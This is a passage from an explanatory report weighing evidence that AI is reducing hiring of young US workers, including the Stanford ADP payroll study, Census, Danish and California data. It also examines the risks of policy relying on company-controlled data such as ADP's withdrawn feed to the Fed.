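Newer figures are less reassuring. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), extended the comparison into 2026. Erika McEntarfer, who led BLS until President Trump fired her in August 2025, co-wrote it. Since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 points among the most exposed workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed. The exposed group's advantage had shrunk from 0.64 points in the earlier study to 0.08, though some of that change may be noise in quarterly data. SIEPR reads the figures as a sign of a softer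 job market overall, which is reasonable because unemployment rose about equally in both groups, but the 2025 result no longer supports the claim that exposed workers are doing better.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, uses the same survey to examine whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast, as it should be if AI were automating jobs on a large scale. A standard measure of this change is the dissimilarity index, half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment. If clerks fall from 10 to 9 percent of workers and nurses rise from 5 to 6 percent, with all else unchanged, the index is 1 percent.

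The Yale lab's October 2025 study found a broadly stable labor market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reports that the mix of jobs has been changing about as fast as it did after 1984, when computers spread through offices, and after 1996, when the commercial internet spread. A later Yale update, using household survey data for early 2026, found no nationwide link between AI exposure and unemployment.

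### Official records on young workers

The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators track changes among young workers better than the household survey does, because they count hires directly. The indicators don't include occupation data, so Tucker (2026), in the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, scored each industry in each state for AI exposure.

Tucker found that after ChatGPT appeared, hiring of people aged 22 to 24 fell immediately in the most exposed fifth of these industry-state groups and stayed lower. Their employment there fell by 12 percent over the next ten quarters, after statistical adjustments, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The pattern held across most sectors.

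By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but the rate can recover even if employers are hiring fewer young people than before. An employer that has 100 young workers and hires 20 a year has a hiring rate of 20 percent. If the group shrinks to 80 and the employer hires 16, the rate is 20 percent again, although the employer has hired four fewer people.

Tucker's study is the best support from official data for the Stanford payroll finding. Its data come from near-complete state records, so the fall in young workers' employment is unlikely to be peculiar to ADP's clients. The cause is less clear. Tucker found signs that some trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic, and estimated that changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

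Denmark's official records come closer to testing whether AI is the cause, because researchers can link workers' use of AI to their pay and hours. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, an update of earlier research, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with the national statistics office to survey people in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, software development and journalism. The latest survey, in late 2024, drew responses from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The economists linked the answers to monthly tax records of earnings, hours and occupation.

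They then compared how outcomes changed for chatbot users and non-users after chatbots arrived. If users' pay rose by 6 percent and that of similar non-users by 5 percent, the estimated effect would be 1 percent. The actual estimates for earnings, hours and wages were all centered on zero and were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. Daily users showed no effect either.

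Work itself had changed much more. Where employers encouraged chatbot use and supplied both tools and training, 93 percent of workers had used chatbots on the job. At workplaces with some initiative of this kind, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job.

Young workers' employment fell in Danish occupations exposed to AI, as it did in the United States. But when Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, they found no difference in hiring, departures or employment of early-career workers. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the decline should have been larger at the workplaces that encouraged their use.

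That seriously challenges an AI explanation, at least for the first two years. But about 40 percent of workers at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots had used them anyway, so the comparison is between workplaces with more use and workplaces with less. The comparison would also miss a firm that stopped hiring because its managers expected AI to improve, or one that lost customers to a competitor with AI. The records end in December 2024, before companies could hand long tasks to AI agents.

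### Official data that arrive every week

Some official data come out faster than anything ADP publishes. Every Thursday, the Labor Department reports new claims for unemployment benefits for the week that ended the previous Saturday, a delay of five days. ADP's weekly estimates have a delay of about two weeks. The first official monthly jobs reports can also be better at catching downturns than their later revisions might suggest. *Initial Jobs Reports from BLS are Very Good At Identifying Downturns* (2025) points out that in 1990 the first report to show falling employment was for July, the month the recession began.

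The national weekly claims figures do not identify occupations, but states can collect this information. People who file in California choose their previous occupation from a menu. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matched those answers to two AI exposure scores, one based on what AI could do and one based on what people use Anthropic's Claude to do. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built the resulting tracker with the state's employment agency. The lab updates it monthly and lets anyone download the totals.

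Through May 2026 the tracker showed no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations. Occupations with high potential exposure accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–25 and 27.8 percent in 2017–19, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Claims did rise in some groups. Among people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed jobs, they went from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area. Hyman and colleagues think the 2023 peak probably reflects the end of the pandemic hiring boom. They find it harder to explain without AI why claims stayed high for so long afterwards, but they do not say that AI was the cause.

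A test of whether the tracker could detect AI-related layoffs used six large employers that had announced mass layoffs and plausibly linked them to AI. Claims from these firms had been running at about 100 a week. They jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for weeks, and a disproportionate share came from workers in exposed occupations. Roughly 58 percent of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. The test shows that the tracker can detect sudden layoffs, but it does not establish that AI caused them, and it did not cover employers that quietly stop hiring.

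Many people who lose work never file for benefits. Beech notes that some don't know they qualify and that some employers discourage claims to hold down their taxes. BLS estimates that in some years most unemployed people did not apply. In 2026 claims have not risen along with the unemployment rate, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Freelancers generally can't claim, and neither can graduates who have yet to find a first job. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims among young people from exposed occupations, which did not surprise them because young workers are less likely to claim. The tracker is fast and official, but it is poorly suited to young workers in exposed occupations, the group in which payroll data show the clearest decline.

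### White-collar jobs that never appeared

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US also focuses on slower hiring. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people never being hired, with AI as one possible cause. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI and is backed by two dozen large companies and philanthropies (Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, 2026).

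The larger of the two losses depends heavily on the assumed trend. In a hypothetical group of 60 million workers, overstating growth by 0.35 percentage points a year for seven years would make about 1.5 million jobs appear to be missing. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on an assumed trend, so it is harder to dismiss. It also covers white-collar workers of all ages, whereas the Stanford economists found a gap only among the young. Neither number separates the effect of AI from the effects of higher interest rates or of companies correcting their pandemic hiring.

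### When harm begins in a small group

The main objection to the reassuring official results is that we would expect to see them even if AI's harm began in a small group. SIEPR itself accepts that AI could be creating pockets of disruption that aggregate data do not easily show. Whether the objection holds depends on how much a problem of the size Stanford reports would have changed each official series.

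Workers aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4 percent of the Stanford sample. Suppose they make up the same share of the most exposed group, and their employment is 19 percent lower than it would otherwise be. If all the missing workers had been laid off and were still looking for work, the group's unemployment rate would be about 1.4 percentage points higher. The household survey would very probably have shown an increase that large.

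But the Stanford economists attribute the gap mainly to reduced hiring, and the survey puts people who were never hired in other categories. A graduate who wanted to write software but works in a café counts as employed in an unexposed occupation. One who goes back to university full time and stops looking for work is outside the labor force. One who is looking for her first job is unemployed but has no previous occupation, so she does not appear in any exposure group.

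The Yale measure would barely move either. In the Stanford sample, the most exposed fifth of occupations accounted for 38.3 percent of jobs, so on the same assumptions the missing young workers would amount to about 0.5 percent of all employment. Even if all of them moved into less exposed occupations, the measure would typically rise by only about half a percentage point. A change of that size would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary growth and decline of occupations.

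These official results are therefore good evidence against mass displacement, but they are weak evidence about how beginners are faring. Tucker used the records best suited to detecting a fall in hiring, and they showed one.

However, people can answer any reassuring statistic, indefinitely, by saying that the harm is still limited to a small group. That claim is testable only if it comes with a prediction. If job displacement is spreading from beginners to experienced staff, unemployment should eventually rise faster among all exposed workers than among everyone else. In SIEPR's figures it had not yet done so, although the gap had nearly closed.

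The Stanford economists first reported the divergence among young workers in August 2025, and Tucker's paper appeared in April 2026. A government that insisted on representative official data would have waited about eight months. That is a long time for a graduate looking for a first job, but it is short compared with the time it takes to set up a national training program.

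## The case against relying on data that companies control

A company's data can be fast, detailed and accurate and still be a poor basis for policy, because the company can withdraw it, change how it calculates a series, or choose which findings to publish. Critics who make this argument would object even if ADP's payroll data covered every worker in the country.

A data holder is a company whose business generates the records and which decides who may use them. It can choose who studies the records and on what terms. It can prevent researchers from joining its records to other information, such as a list of employers that have bought AI. It can also review results before researchers publish them, and it can stop supplying the data. Unless a law or contract requires it to, the company does not have to explain how it uses any of these powers.

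A company can also effectively end a data series by changing its method, because a different series then continues under the same name. ADP had a good reason to revise its national jobs estimate in January 2026. ADP Research says that ADP's clients tend to be more resilient and grow faster than employers in general, and that more frequent adjustment corrects for this. But in Econbrowser's comparison, the revised series tracked the official one less closely.

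The critics' larger fear is capture, in which a public body comes to depend on the companies that supply its information and defers to them. This can happen even if no company uses its powers, because officials who fear losing the data may not ask awkward questions.

### How the Fed lost ADP's weekly data

ADP had given the Federal Reserve anonymized payroll and earnings data for free since at least 2018, according to *The Fed just lost a key data feed on the job market* (Roytburg, 2025). Fed staff turned the data into a weekly measure of employment. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter that the measure covered about a fifth of private-sector workers and ran about a week behind events (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Jerome Powell, then the Fed chair, called it "an independent read on payroll employment" in a 2019 speech.

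In *Let's Get On with It*, a speech on August 28, 2025, Fed governor Waller argued for cutting interest rates because the job market was weakening. In a footnote, he wrote that the weekly ADP measure had broadly matched the official employer survey from May to July, and that preliminary estimates for the following weeks showed further deterioration. At the time, ADP published only a monthly report, so outsiders could not check the newer figures.

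ADP then stopped sending the data. Roytburg puts the cutoff in late August, but according to Warren's letter the exact timing is unclear. Dayen broke the story in *The American Prospect* in October, three weeks into the government shutdown. His sources said that ADP was unhappy about Waller's disclosure, perhaps because its other clients hadn't known of the arrangement. They also said that Powell had written to ADP, urgently asking it to resume sending the data.

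This account of ADP's motive rests on anonymous sources, and parts of the record don't fit it well. Powell had spoken about the data six years earlier. When asked about the arrangement on television on October 1, ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, said the Fed's own documents mentioned ADP data, "so it wasn't a secret". A person familiar with the matter confirmed that the cutoff followed Waller's speech, but Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Loss of ADP Labor Statistics Adds to Data Vacuum* (2025) described the trigger as unclear.

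Warren wrote to ADP's chief executive on October 27 to ask whether the reports were accurate, why ADP had ended the Fed's access, whether ADP and the Fed were in talks, and whether ADP could publish the weekly data at least until the shutdown ended. She asked for answers by November 7.

The next day, ADP launched a weekly estimate for the public. The letter could not have prompted the launch in a single day, and Richardson said she had been considering weekly figures since joining ADP five years earlier. *ADP Rolls Out Weekly U.S. Payrolls After Halting Data to Fed* (Pickert, 2025) reports that she declined to elaborate when reporters asked about the Fed's data. ADP has given no public reason for the cutoff.

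Erica Groshen, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, suggested several possible reasons to Roytburg. ADP might have found a flaw in its data and wanted to fix it first, which she said would be responsible. It might have worried about how the arrangement looked to clients or shareholders, or wanted to avoid seeming to influence interest rates. These are guesses, and some would reflect well on the company.

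The public estimate did not replace what the Fed had lost.

| | Fed's data, until 2025 | Public estimate, from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Anonymized payroll and earnings data | One national figure for the change in jobs |
| Delay | About a week | 17 days at launch |
| Calculation | By Fed staff | By ADP, as a four-week average |
| Users | The Fed | Anyone |

Averaging over four weeks also softens sudden changes. If employers added 10,000 jobs a week for three weeks and then cut 100,000 in the fourth, the published figure would be an average loss of 17,500 a week.

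The public series was still running a year later, when it showed an average gain of 20,000 jobs a week for the four weeks to September 5 (ADP, 2026). Nobody has publicly reported that the Fed regained its own data.

It isn't clear how much harm the cutoff did. Powell said in October 2025 that state unemployment claims and ADP's published figures still gave a plausible picture of the job market. There is no evidence that the missing data changed an interest rate decision. Daly lists ADP among the private sources that filled the gap during the shutdown.

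The government's own statistics had stopped as well. Warren complained that the administration was holding back a September jobs report that was ready for release. Public ownership therefore doesn't guarantee that data will be published. But Warren could cite a law requiring the government to publish jobs data at least monthly, while she could only urge ADP to share more.

The episode also made access more equal. Claudia Sahm argues in the IMF article that when the Fed relies on closed data, outsiders cannot verify its analysis, and only investors who pay for the data can see what the Fed sees. ADP now releases its weekly estimate to everyone at the same time. But if Dayen's sources are right, the Fed lost its data because a governor told the public about the data. Other officials would then have a reason to keep quiet about the private data they use, which would make the Fed less open than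 it claims to be.

### The terms of the Stanford payroll study

ADP's agreement with Stanford illustrates the other three powers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose in their August 2026 paper that ADP provided its payroll records under a data-use agreement and that they cannot make the records public. ADP may review the paper to keep confidential information from being disclosed. The company also supports the Stanford Digital Economy Lab as a member of the lab's Corporate Affiliate Program and sponsors a separate research project there. The lab also works with ADP on the company's national jobs report, as ADP (2025) noted when it launched the weekly series.

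The right of review is narrow, since it covers confidential information and gives ADP no stated say over conclusions. The paper suggests that ADP has not used this right to protect its reputation. According to the abstract, the divergence among young workers is larger in ADP's sample than in national surveys, an unflattering result for a company that promotes its data as a guide to the national job market.

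A lab that depends on one company for its best-known data, and also receives money from it, has reasons to stay on good terms with that company. It might choose its next research question to protect the relationship, and no disclosure note would reveal that. There is no public evidence that this has happened at Stanford.

ADP anonymizes the employers in its data, so the economists cannot find out which of them use AI. Researchers could normally look for signs of adoption in a company's job postings or earnings calls, but they need its name to do so. This makes it harder to tell whether AI caused job cuts. If two banks each cut 15 percent of their youngest analysts and only one had adopted AI, that would suggest that something other than AI caused the cuts. If only the bank with AI had made cuts, AI would be a more likely cause.

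Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead grouped states by their use of Anthropic's models relative to the size of their labor force. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19 percent, in the states with the heaviest use. This is much weaker evidence than a comparison of employers, because those states may also have more technology companies or higher housing costs. Grouping states this way also makes the study depend on data from a second company.

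Access to the data also matters for checking errors. According to the paper, anyone can download occupation-level results from the Canaries Dashboard and ask the researchers for their code. But only someone with ADP's records can examine earlier steps, such as how workers were assigned to occupations. Job titles were missing for roughly 30 percent of the sample, and the researchers filled in what they could from the same worker's other months. When they improved these steps for the latest version, the main descriptive results changed little, but the comparisons within firms proved more sensitive. To their credit, the researchers reported this, since nobody without access to the records could have discovered it.

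### When an AI developer studies its own product

AI developers hold the records of how people use their models and employ many of the researchers who study that use. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on harms such as job losses. At least two members of its economic research team had left, according to *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), eWeek's summary of WIRED's account.

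The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, writing in a farewell message that his team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". He later joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The team's head, chief economist Aaron Chatterji, reportedly answered to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs and is known for political damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

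OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. In an internal message, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects, but that because it was putting AI into the world and not just studying it, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes".

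Much of the account comes from anonymous sources, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a finished study that OpenAI blocked. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had made a similar complaint when he left in October 2024, saying that the company's prominence made it hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him. Kwon's message is ambiguous, since a company could "take agency" by publishing bad news and acting on it, or by holding the news back until it had a solution.

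Selective publication can mislead even if every published study is sound. Suppose AI has no effect on employment in some occupation, and a developer runs many independent studies of it, each with a standard error of 2 percentage points. By chance, about half will show a gain and half a loss. If the developer publishes only the studies that show gains, the published estimates will average a gain of about 1.6 points (2 × √(2/π), the average size of the chance error). An outside economist could check each paper and find no mistake, but she would need to know about the unpublished studies to detect the bias.

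An AI developer has reasons both to understate and to overstate job losses, so readers can't tell in which direction to discount its findings. Evidence of job losses could bring regulation, taxes or public anger, so the developer may gain from playing them down. But it may also gain from playing them up, because customers hoping to cut their wage bills and investors valuing the company may be glad to hear that a model can do an analyst's job. A card company whose economists study its own records, as Ramp's do, faces a similar conflict.

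The dispute over Anthropic shows how hard it is to judge a company's motives from outside. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large amounts of white-collar work. David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser for AI, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means getting rules written to suit one company, usually at the expense of smaller rivals. Amodei rejected the charge in a public statement in October 2025, pointing out that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the California safety law it had supported exempted smaller companies.

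Sacks attacked Anthropic's lobbying but offered no evidence that its data on AI use were wrong. Readers cannot tell from a warning by Amodei whether it is candor, marketing or both. They can judge Anthropic's data better, but only to the extent that the company lets outsiders examine how it produced the data.

### Industry advisers at the Fed

Capture can also come through the people who interpret the data. The Fed's task force on productivity and jobs, one of those Warsh announced in June 2026, has three outside members: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma, who runs Xbox; and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at the Anthropic Institute. In August, Democratic senators led by Raphael Warnock and Warren objected that all three had "direct financial ties to the AI industry" and that none represented workers, according to FedScoop's *Democrats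 stump for labor representation on Fed’s AI task force* (2026).

Warsh had already faced the criticism at a Senate hearing in July. He called it a "fair question" but said, "We haven't outsourced this decision to three people." He said the three were among the smartest people he knew and would only make recommendations.

The senators have shown a conflict of interest but not capture, which would require evidence that the Fed deferred to its advisers, for example by adopting a conclusion that its own staff's analysis contradicted. Warsh told a House committee in July that AI "hasn't displaced workers" so far, but the task force had not yet made any recommendations, and official data show no mass displacement either. The more immediate concern is that the group might overlook changes to daily tasks that workers could describe but that neither an investor nor a payroll file would reveal.

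### What companies risk by sharing

Companies have good reasons to limit what they share. Payroll records show what named people earn at named firms, and removing the names may not hide who they are. If a small town has only one 24-year-old actuary, a row listing age, occupation, place and pay reveals her salary. Joining the records to other data makes such people easier to identify. The anonymity that stops the Stanford economists from seeing which firms adopted AI also protects ADP's clients and their staff. If someone's pay leaked, workers could sue the payroll company, and so could clients whose contracts promised confidentiality.

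Sharing data also takes money and staff time, and earns the company little. ADP's business is selling payroll services to employers. Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* calls economic data a "side hustle" for companies like ADP, Visa and Bank of America, one that brings them publicity and goodwill. Axios suspects that someone at ADP feared the Fed arrangement could damage relations with clients. Groshen imagined investors asking why ADP was giving its data away when the Fed could pay for it.

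Economists call reliable statistics a public good because many people benefit from them without paying. If a data series costs a company $1 million a year to maintain and brings it $600,000 worth of publicity, the company has a reason to drop it, even if the series improves policy enough to save everyone else $50 million. Mester (2026), a former president of the Cleveland Fed, argues more generally in *The Importance of High-Quality Data in Monetary Policymaking* that private firms will not consider these wider benefits when they decide what to fund. She concludes that governments should keep paying for official statistics and use private data to complement them.

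Official statistics, however, already depend partly on company data. Sahm notes that BLS uses company data in place of surveys for several parts of the consumer price index, including used cars, airline tickets and wireless contracts. If a supplier stopped sharing its data or sharply raised its price, BLS would have to find a replacement.

Much of the research on AI and jobs exists because companies volunteered their records. No law required ADP to open its files to Stanford or to send data to the Fed before the pandemic, when that data proved most useful. If governments met every offer of data with suspicion or new obligations, companies might offer less. Refusing to use any company data would also have drawbacks, such as the eight-month wait for official evidence on young workers.

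The harm done if a company withdraws its data depends on how a government uses that data. If ADP ended Stanford's access, the published findings would remain, and researchers could keep testing them against official records. It would be much worse if a law had tied extra unemployment benefits to the payroll series. Officials would no longer have the figure they needed to apply the law, and a business decision by ADP could determine whether laid-off workers received the extra benefits.

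## Do payroll records show a national problem or a feature of the sample?

The best-known payroll evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of firms that use the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 revision describes a national problem if those firms hire much as other American employers do, but otherwise its finding may apply mostly to ADP's clients. The three Stanford economists checked this by repeating part of their analysis on a large government survey, where the gap was only a sixth as large.

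### Which workers are in the sample

ADP's clients employ more than 26 million people, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the records of only 3.5 to 5 million a month. They keep only firms that used ADP for payroll in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Without this rule, a company that moved its 500 staff to ADP in 2024 would look like 500 new jobs. But the rule also removes every firm that opened or closed during those years. They also keep only full-time workers under 70 with positive earnings. A second, smaller panel goes back to January 2018, which lets them look at trends from well before ChatGPT.

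ADP sorts jobs into more than 7,000 standard titles, such as "search engine optimization specialist", and its research team gives each title an official occupation code. Titles are missing for about 30 percent of the sample. The economists fill each gap with the worker's most recent earlier code or, if there is none, the next later one, and drop anyone who still has no code. The share of missing codes varies little by age but more by industry, and it jumped in September and October 2025, so a payroll series can change even when hiring doesn't.

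The size of the result depends on how the economists fill the gaps. With the gaps left unfilled, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 8 percent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. Filling them with earlier codes only gives a fall of 7 percent, and filling them with both earlier and later codes, the method used for the headline result, gives a fall of 12 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the choice does not drive their findings. Employment fell under all three methods, but the fall is at least 50 percent larger under the one they chose.

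One possible reason is that codes from later months can fill gaps in November 2022 but not in June 2026, the last month in the data. The method would then add workers to the starting count but not to the final one. This would also happen in less exposed occupations, so part of the effect should cancel out when the economists compare them with more exposed ones.

### The kept-pace gap

The headline number compares two groups of workers aged 22 to 25. One group works in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations and the other in the remaining three. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11 percent in the exposed group and grew by about 10 percent in the other. The kept-pace gap is how far employment in exposed jobs lies below where it would be had it grown like employment in less exposed jobs:

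1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

For every 1,000 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 890 by June 2026, 19 percent fewer than the 1,100 there would have been if the group had kept pace.

Employment in these jobs fell by 11 percent. The rest of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, and that growth is the hardest part of the finding to confirm.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, growth in other jobs offset most of the fall in exposed jobs. Exposed jobs made up about 57 percent of the group's employment in November 2022, so an 11 percent fall in those jobs lowered its total employment by about 6 percent. Growth in the other jobs added back about 4 percentage points, leaving the total 1.9 percent lower.

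The headline result reflects a small number of people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard uses nearly the same panel as the headline result, and that panel had 4.6 million workers in November 2022, about 340,000 of them aged 22 to 25. If 57 percent of those young workers held exposed jobs, the difference between their employment falling 11 percent and growing 10 percent is about 41,000 people, an average of fewer than two at each of 25,000 firms. The national number would be far larger if other employers had behaved the same way.

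### Older workers and pay

Across all ages, employment in the panel grew by about 6 percent, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths, it grew by about 10 percent, as it did among young people in less exposed jobs. This is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no widespread displacement.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with a 95 percent range of roughly 11 to 25. Among those aged 26 to 30, the gap was 5 points and not statistically significant, though it was 7 points and significant in the panel that starts in 2021.

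A gap among people in their late twenties may reflect weaker hiring of beginners a few years earlier, rather than AI beginning to replace more experienced staff. Most people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so firms that hired fewer beginners in 2023 would have fewer workers in their late twenties three years later, even if they never cut an experienced job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, picked up through practice. To test this, they had an OpenAI model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on each kind of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for young workers is no longer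 statistically significant once they account for how many graduates an occupation employs, so it may reflect something else about graduate jobs.

Starting salaries for young hires had no obvious relationship with AI exposure, though they might have been lower in exposed jobs if firms wanted fewer beginners. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay rose somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. These figures exclude bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations. If a bank halved its analysts' bonuses but kept their salaries steady, the figures would not change.

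### Fewer hires

A group of workers can shrink because more people leave or because fewer arrive. The economists count a hire when someone who wasn't on a firm's payroll the month before appears on it, and a separation when someone disappears from it. They add up each over 12 months and divide by the group's size a year earlier.

Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for every age group and level of AI exposure. Among young workers, the separation rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. A wave of layoffs would have raised it. But young workers' hiring rates in these two groups of occupations diverged after 2022.

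The people affected by a hiring slowdown are harder to identify than people who are laid off. Laid-off workers can name the job they lost, and many claim unemployment benefits, so officials can count them and offer help. But nobody can identify a graduate whom an insurer would have hired three years ago and didn't hire this year.

Hiring can also slow for reasons other than AI. Employers put off hiring when they are unsure about demand, and they have fewer vacancies to fill when fewer people quit. Newcomers suffer most in such a market. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that this could hit AI-exposed occupations hardest, because more of their workers start at 22 or later, after college. But they find a similar divergence in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, which makes that explanation less convincing.

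This kind of warning is useful because it can come while the damage is still easy to undo. An employer that froze graduate hiring this year can start again next year, and nobody has yet lost a career. If the freeze lasts, much of the harm comes later. A firm that hires no junior accountants in 2026 will have none with six years' experience to promote in 2032.

### From 13 to 19 percent

The study's headline figure has gone from 13 to 16 to 19 percent, but the economists changed the measure between the second and third figures, so the 19 percent is not directly comparable with the earlier two.

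The 13 percent figure is based on data to July 2025, and the 16 percent figure on data to September 2025. Both came from a regression that compared exposed and less exposed young workers and controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm. The 19 percent figure is the kept-pace gap, which is not adjusted for those shocks. That gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it still clearly worsened, by four percentage points in eleven months.

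Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the new measure partly because it "requires no modeling choices". It avoids the choices involved in a regression, but the result still depends on which exposure scores they use, where they divide the occupations and how they fill in missing codes.

Their older measure has also become less reliable. For the revision, they improved how they match ADP's occupations to exposure scores and began filling in missing codes. They then reran the within-firm regression with the first release's sample rules.

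| Young workers' relative employment within firms, in log points | August 2025 release | Same rules, data to June 2026 | Looser rules, data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quintile | −11.7 | −5.3 (not significant) | −6.8 |
| Second most exposed quintile | −10.5 | −12.8 | −11.3 |

The result held up well for the second most exposed quintile. For the most exposed quintile, where any effect of AI should be easiest to see, the estimate fell by more than half. It is no longer statistically significant under the original rules for including firms, but it is significant under looser rules that let in more firms.

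That weakens one of the main advantages of payroll data over the household survey, the ability to compare workers at the same employer. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that the sensitivity raises "legitimate questions" about the cause and about how far the results apply beyond the sample.

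### The same workers in a government survey

Some evidence suggests that the pattern is broad. In ADP's data, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell in every region, by about 21 percent in the West, 13 percent in the Northeast, 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South. The decline also persists when technology firms are excluded. Tucker's study of state records found a similar fall among young workers in exposed industries. The Dallas Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) found that AI exposure was associated with employment declines only among younger workers.

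The size of the gap is much harder to confirm. The monthly household survey is too small, with only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month, and its estimates for such occupations often jump by 20 percent from one month to the next. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used the American Community Survey (ACS), which is far larger but slower. They sorted its workers aged 22 to 25 by the same exposure scores and compared employment growth from 2022 to 2024 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

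Growth in the most exposed fifth was 13.2 percentage points lower in ADP's data but only 2.2 points lower in the ACS, with a 95 percent range from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher. Limiting the ACS to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, changed the ACS difference only slightly, to 1.9 points.

The two sources agree in some industries and conflict in others. In the table, a gap of −0.231 means employment growth in the most exposed fifth was 23.1 points lower than in the least exposed fifth.

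| Sector | Share of young workers, ADP | Share of young workers, ACS | Gap, ADP | Gap, ACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 34% | 22% | −0.231 | −0.213 |
| Goods-producing | 23% | 20% | −0.037 | +0.057 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 18% | 21% | −0.109 | −0.049 |
| Education, health and public administration | 16% | 24% | −0.074 | +0.245 |
| Leisure and other services | 10% | 14% | −0.080 | −0.015 |

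The agreement in the first row is the best evidence that the gap in ADP's records is real. That row covers the offices where people use AI most readily, and a representative survey shows nearly the same gap there. The survey's error range is wide, from 7 to 35 points, but it excludes zero.

ADP's sample has too many of these workers and too few in schools, hospitals and government. A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Combining ADP's gap in each sector with the ACS's sector shares reduces the overall gap from about 13 points to about 11. Replacing ADP's figure for education, health and public administration with the ACS's figure reduces it further, to about 3. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from that one sector. (The calculation ignores how unevenly exposed and unexposed jobs are spread across sectors, so it could be off by a few points.)

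### Did less exposed jobs really grow?

Comparing ADP and the ACS separately for the least and most exposed occupations raises more doubt about the 19 percent. In ADP's data, young workers' employment in the least exposed fifth of occupations grew 11 to 17 percent in every sector from 2022 to 2024. Among full-time employees in the ACS, it did not grow. But the two sources are close for the most exposed fifth, where the ACS shows a fall of about 2 percent and ADP's figures imply a change between a 2 percent fall and a 4 percent rise.

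Over those two years, the sources broadly agreed about young people in exposed jobs but differed on whether employment was booming among young cleaners, warehouse workers and home health aides. If ADP's records exaggerate that boom, they also exaggerate how far employment in exposed jobs fell behind. The 19 percent figure has the same weakness, although it uses a broader comparison group and runs to 2026.

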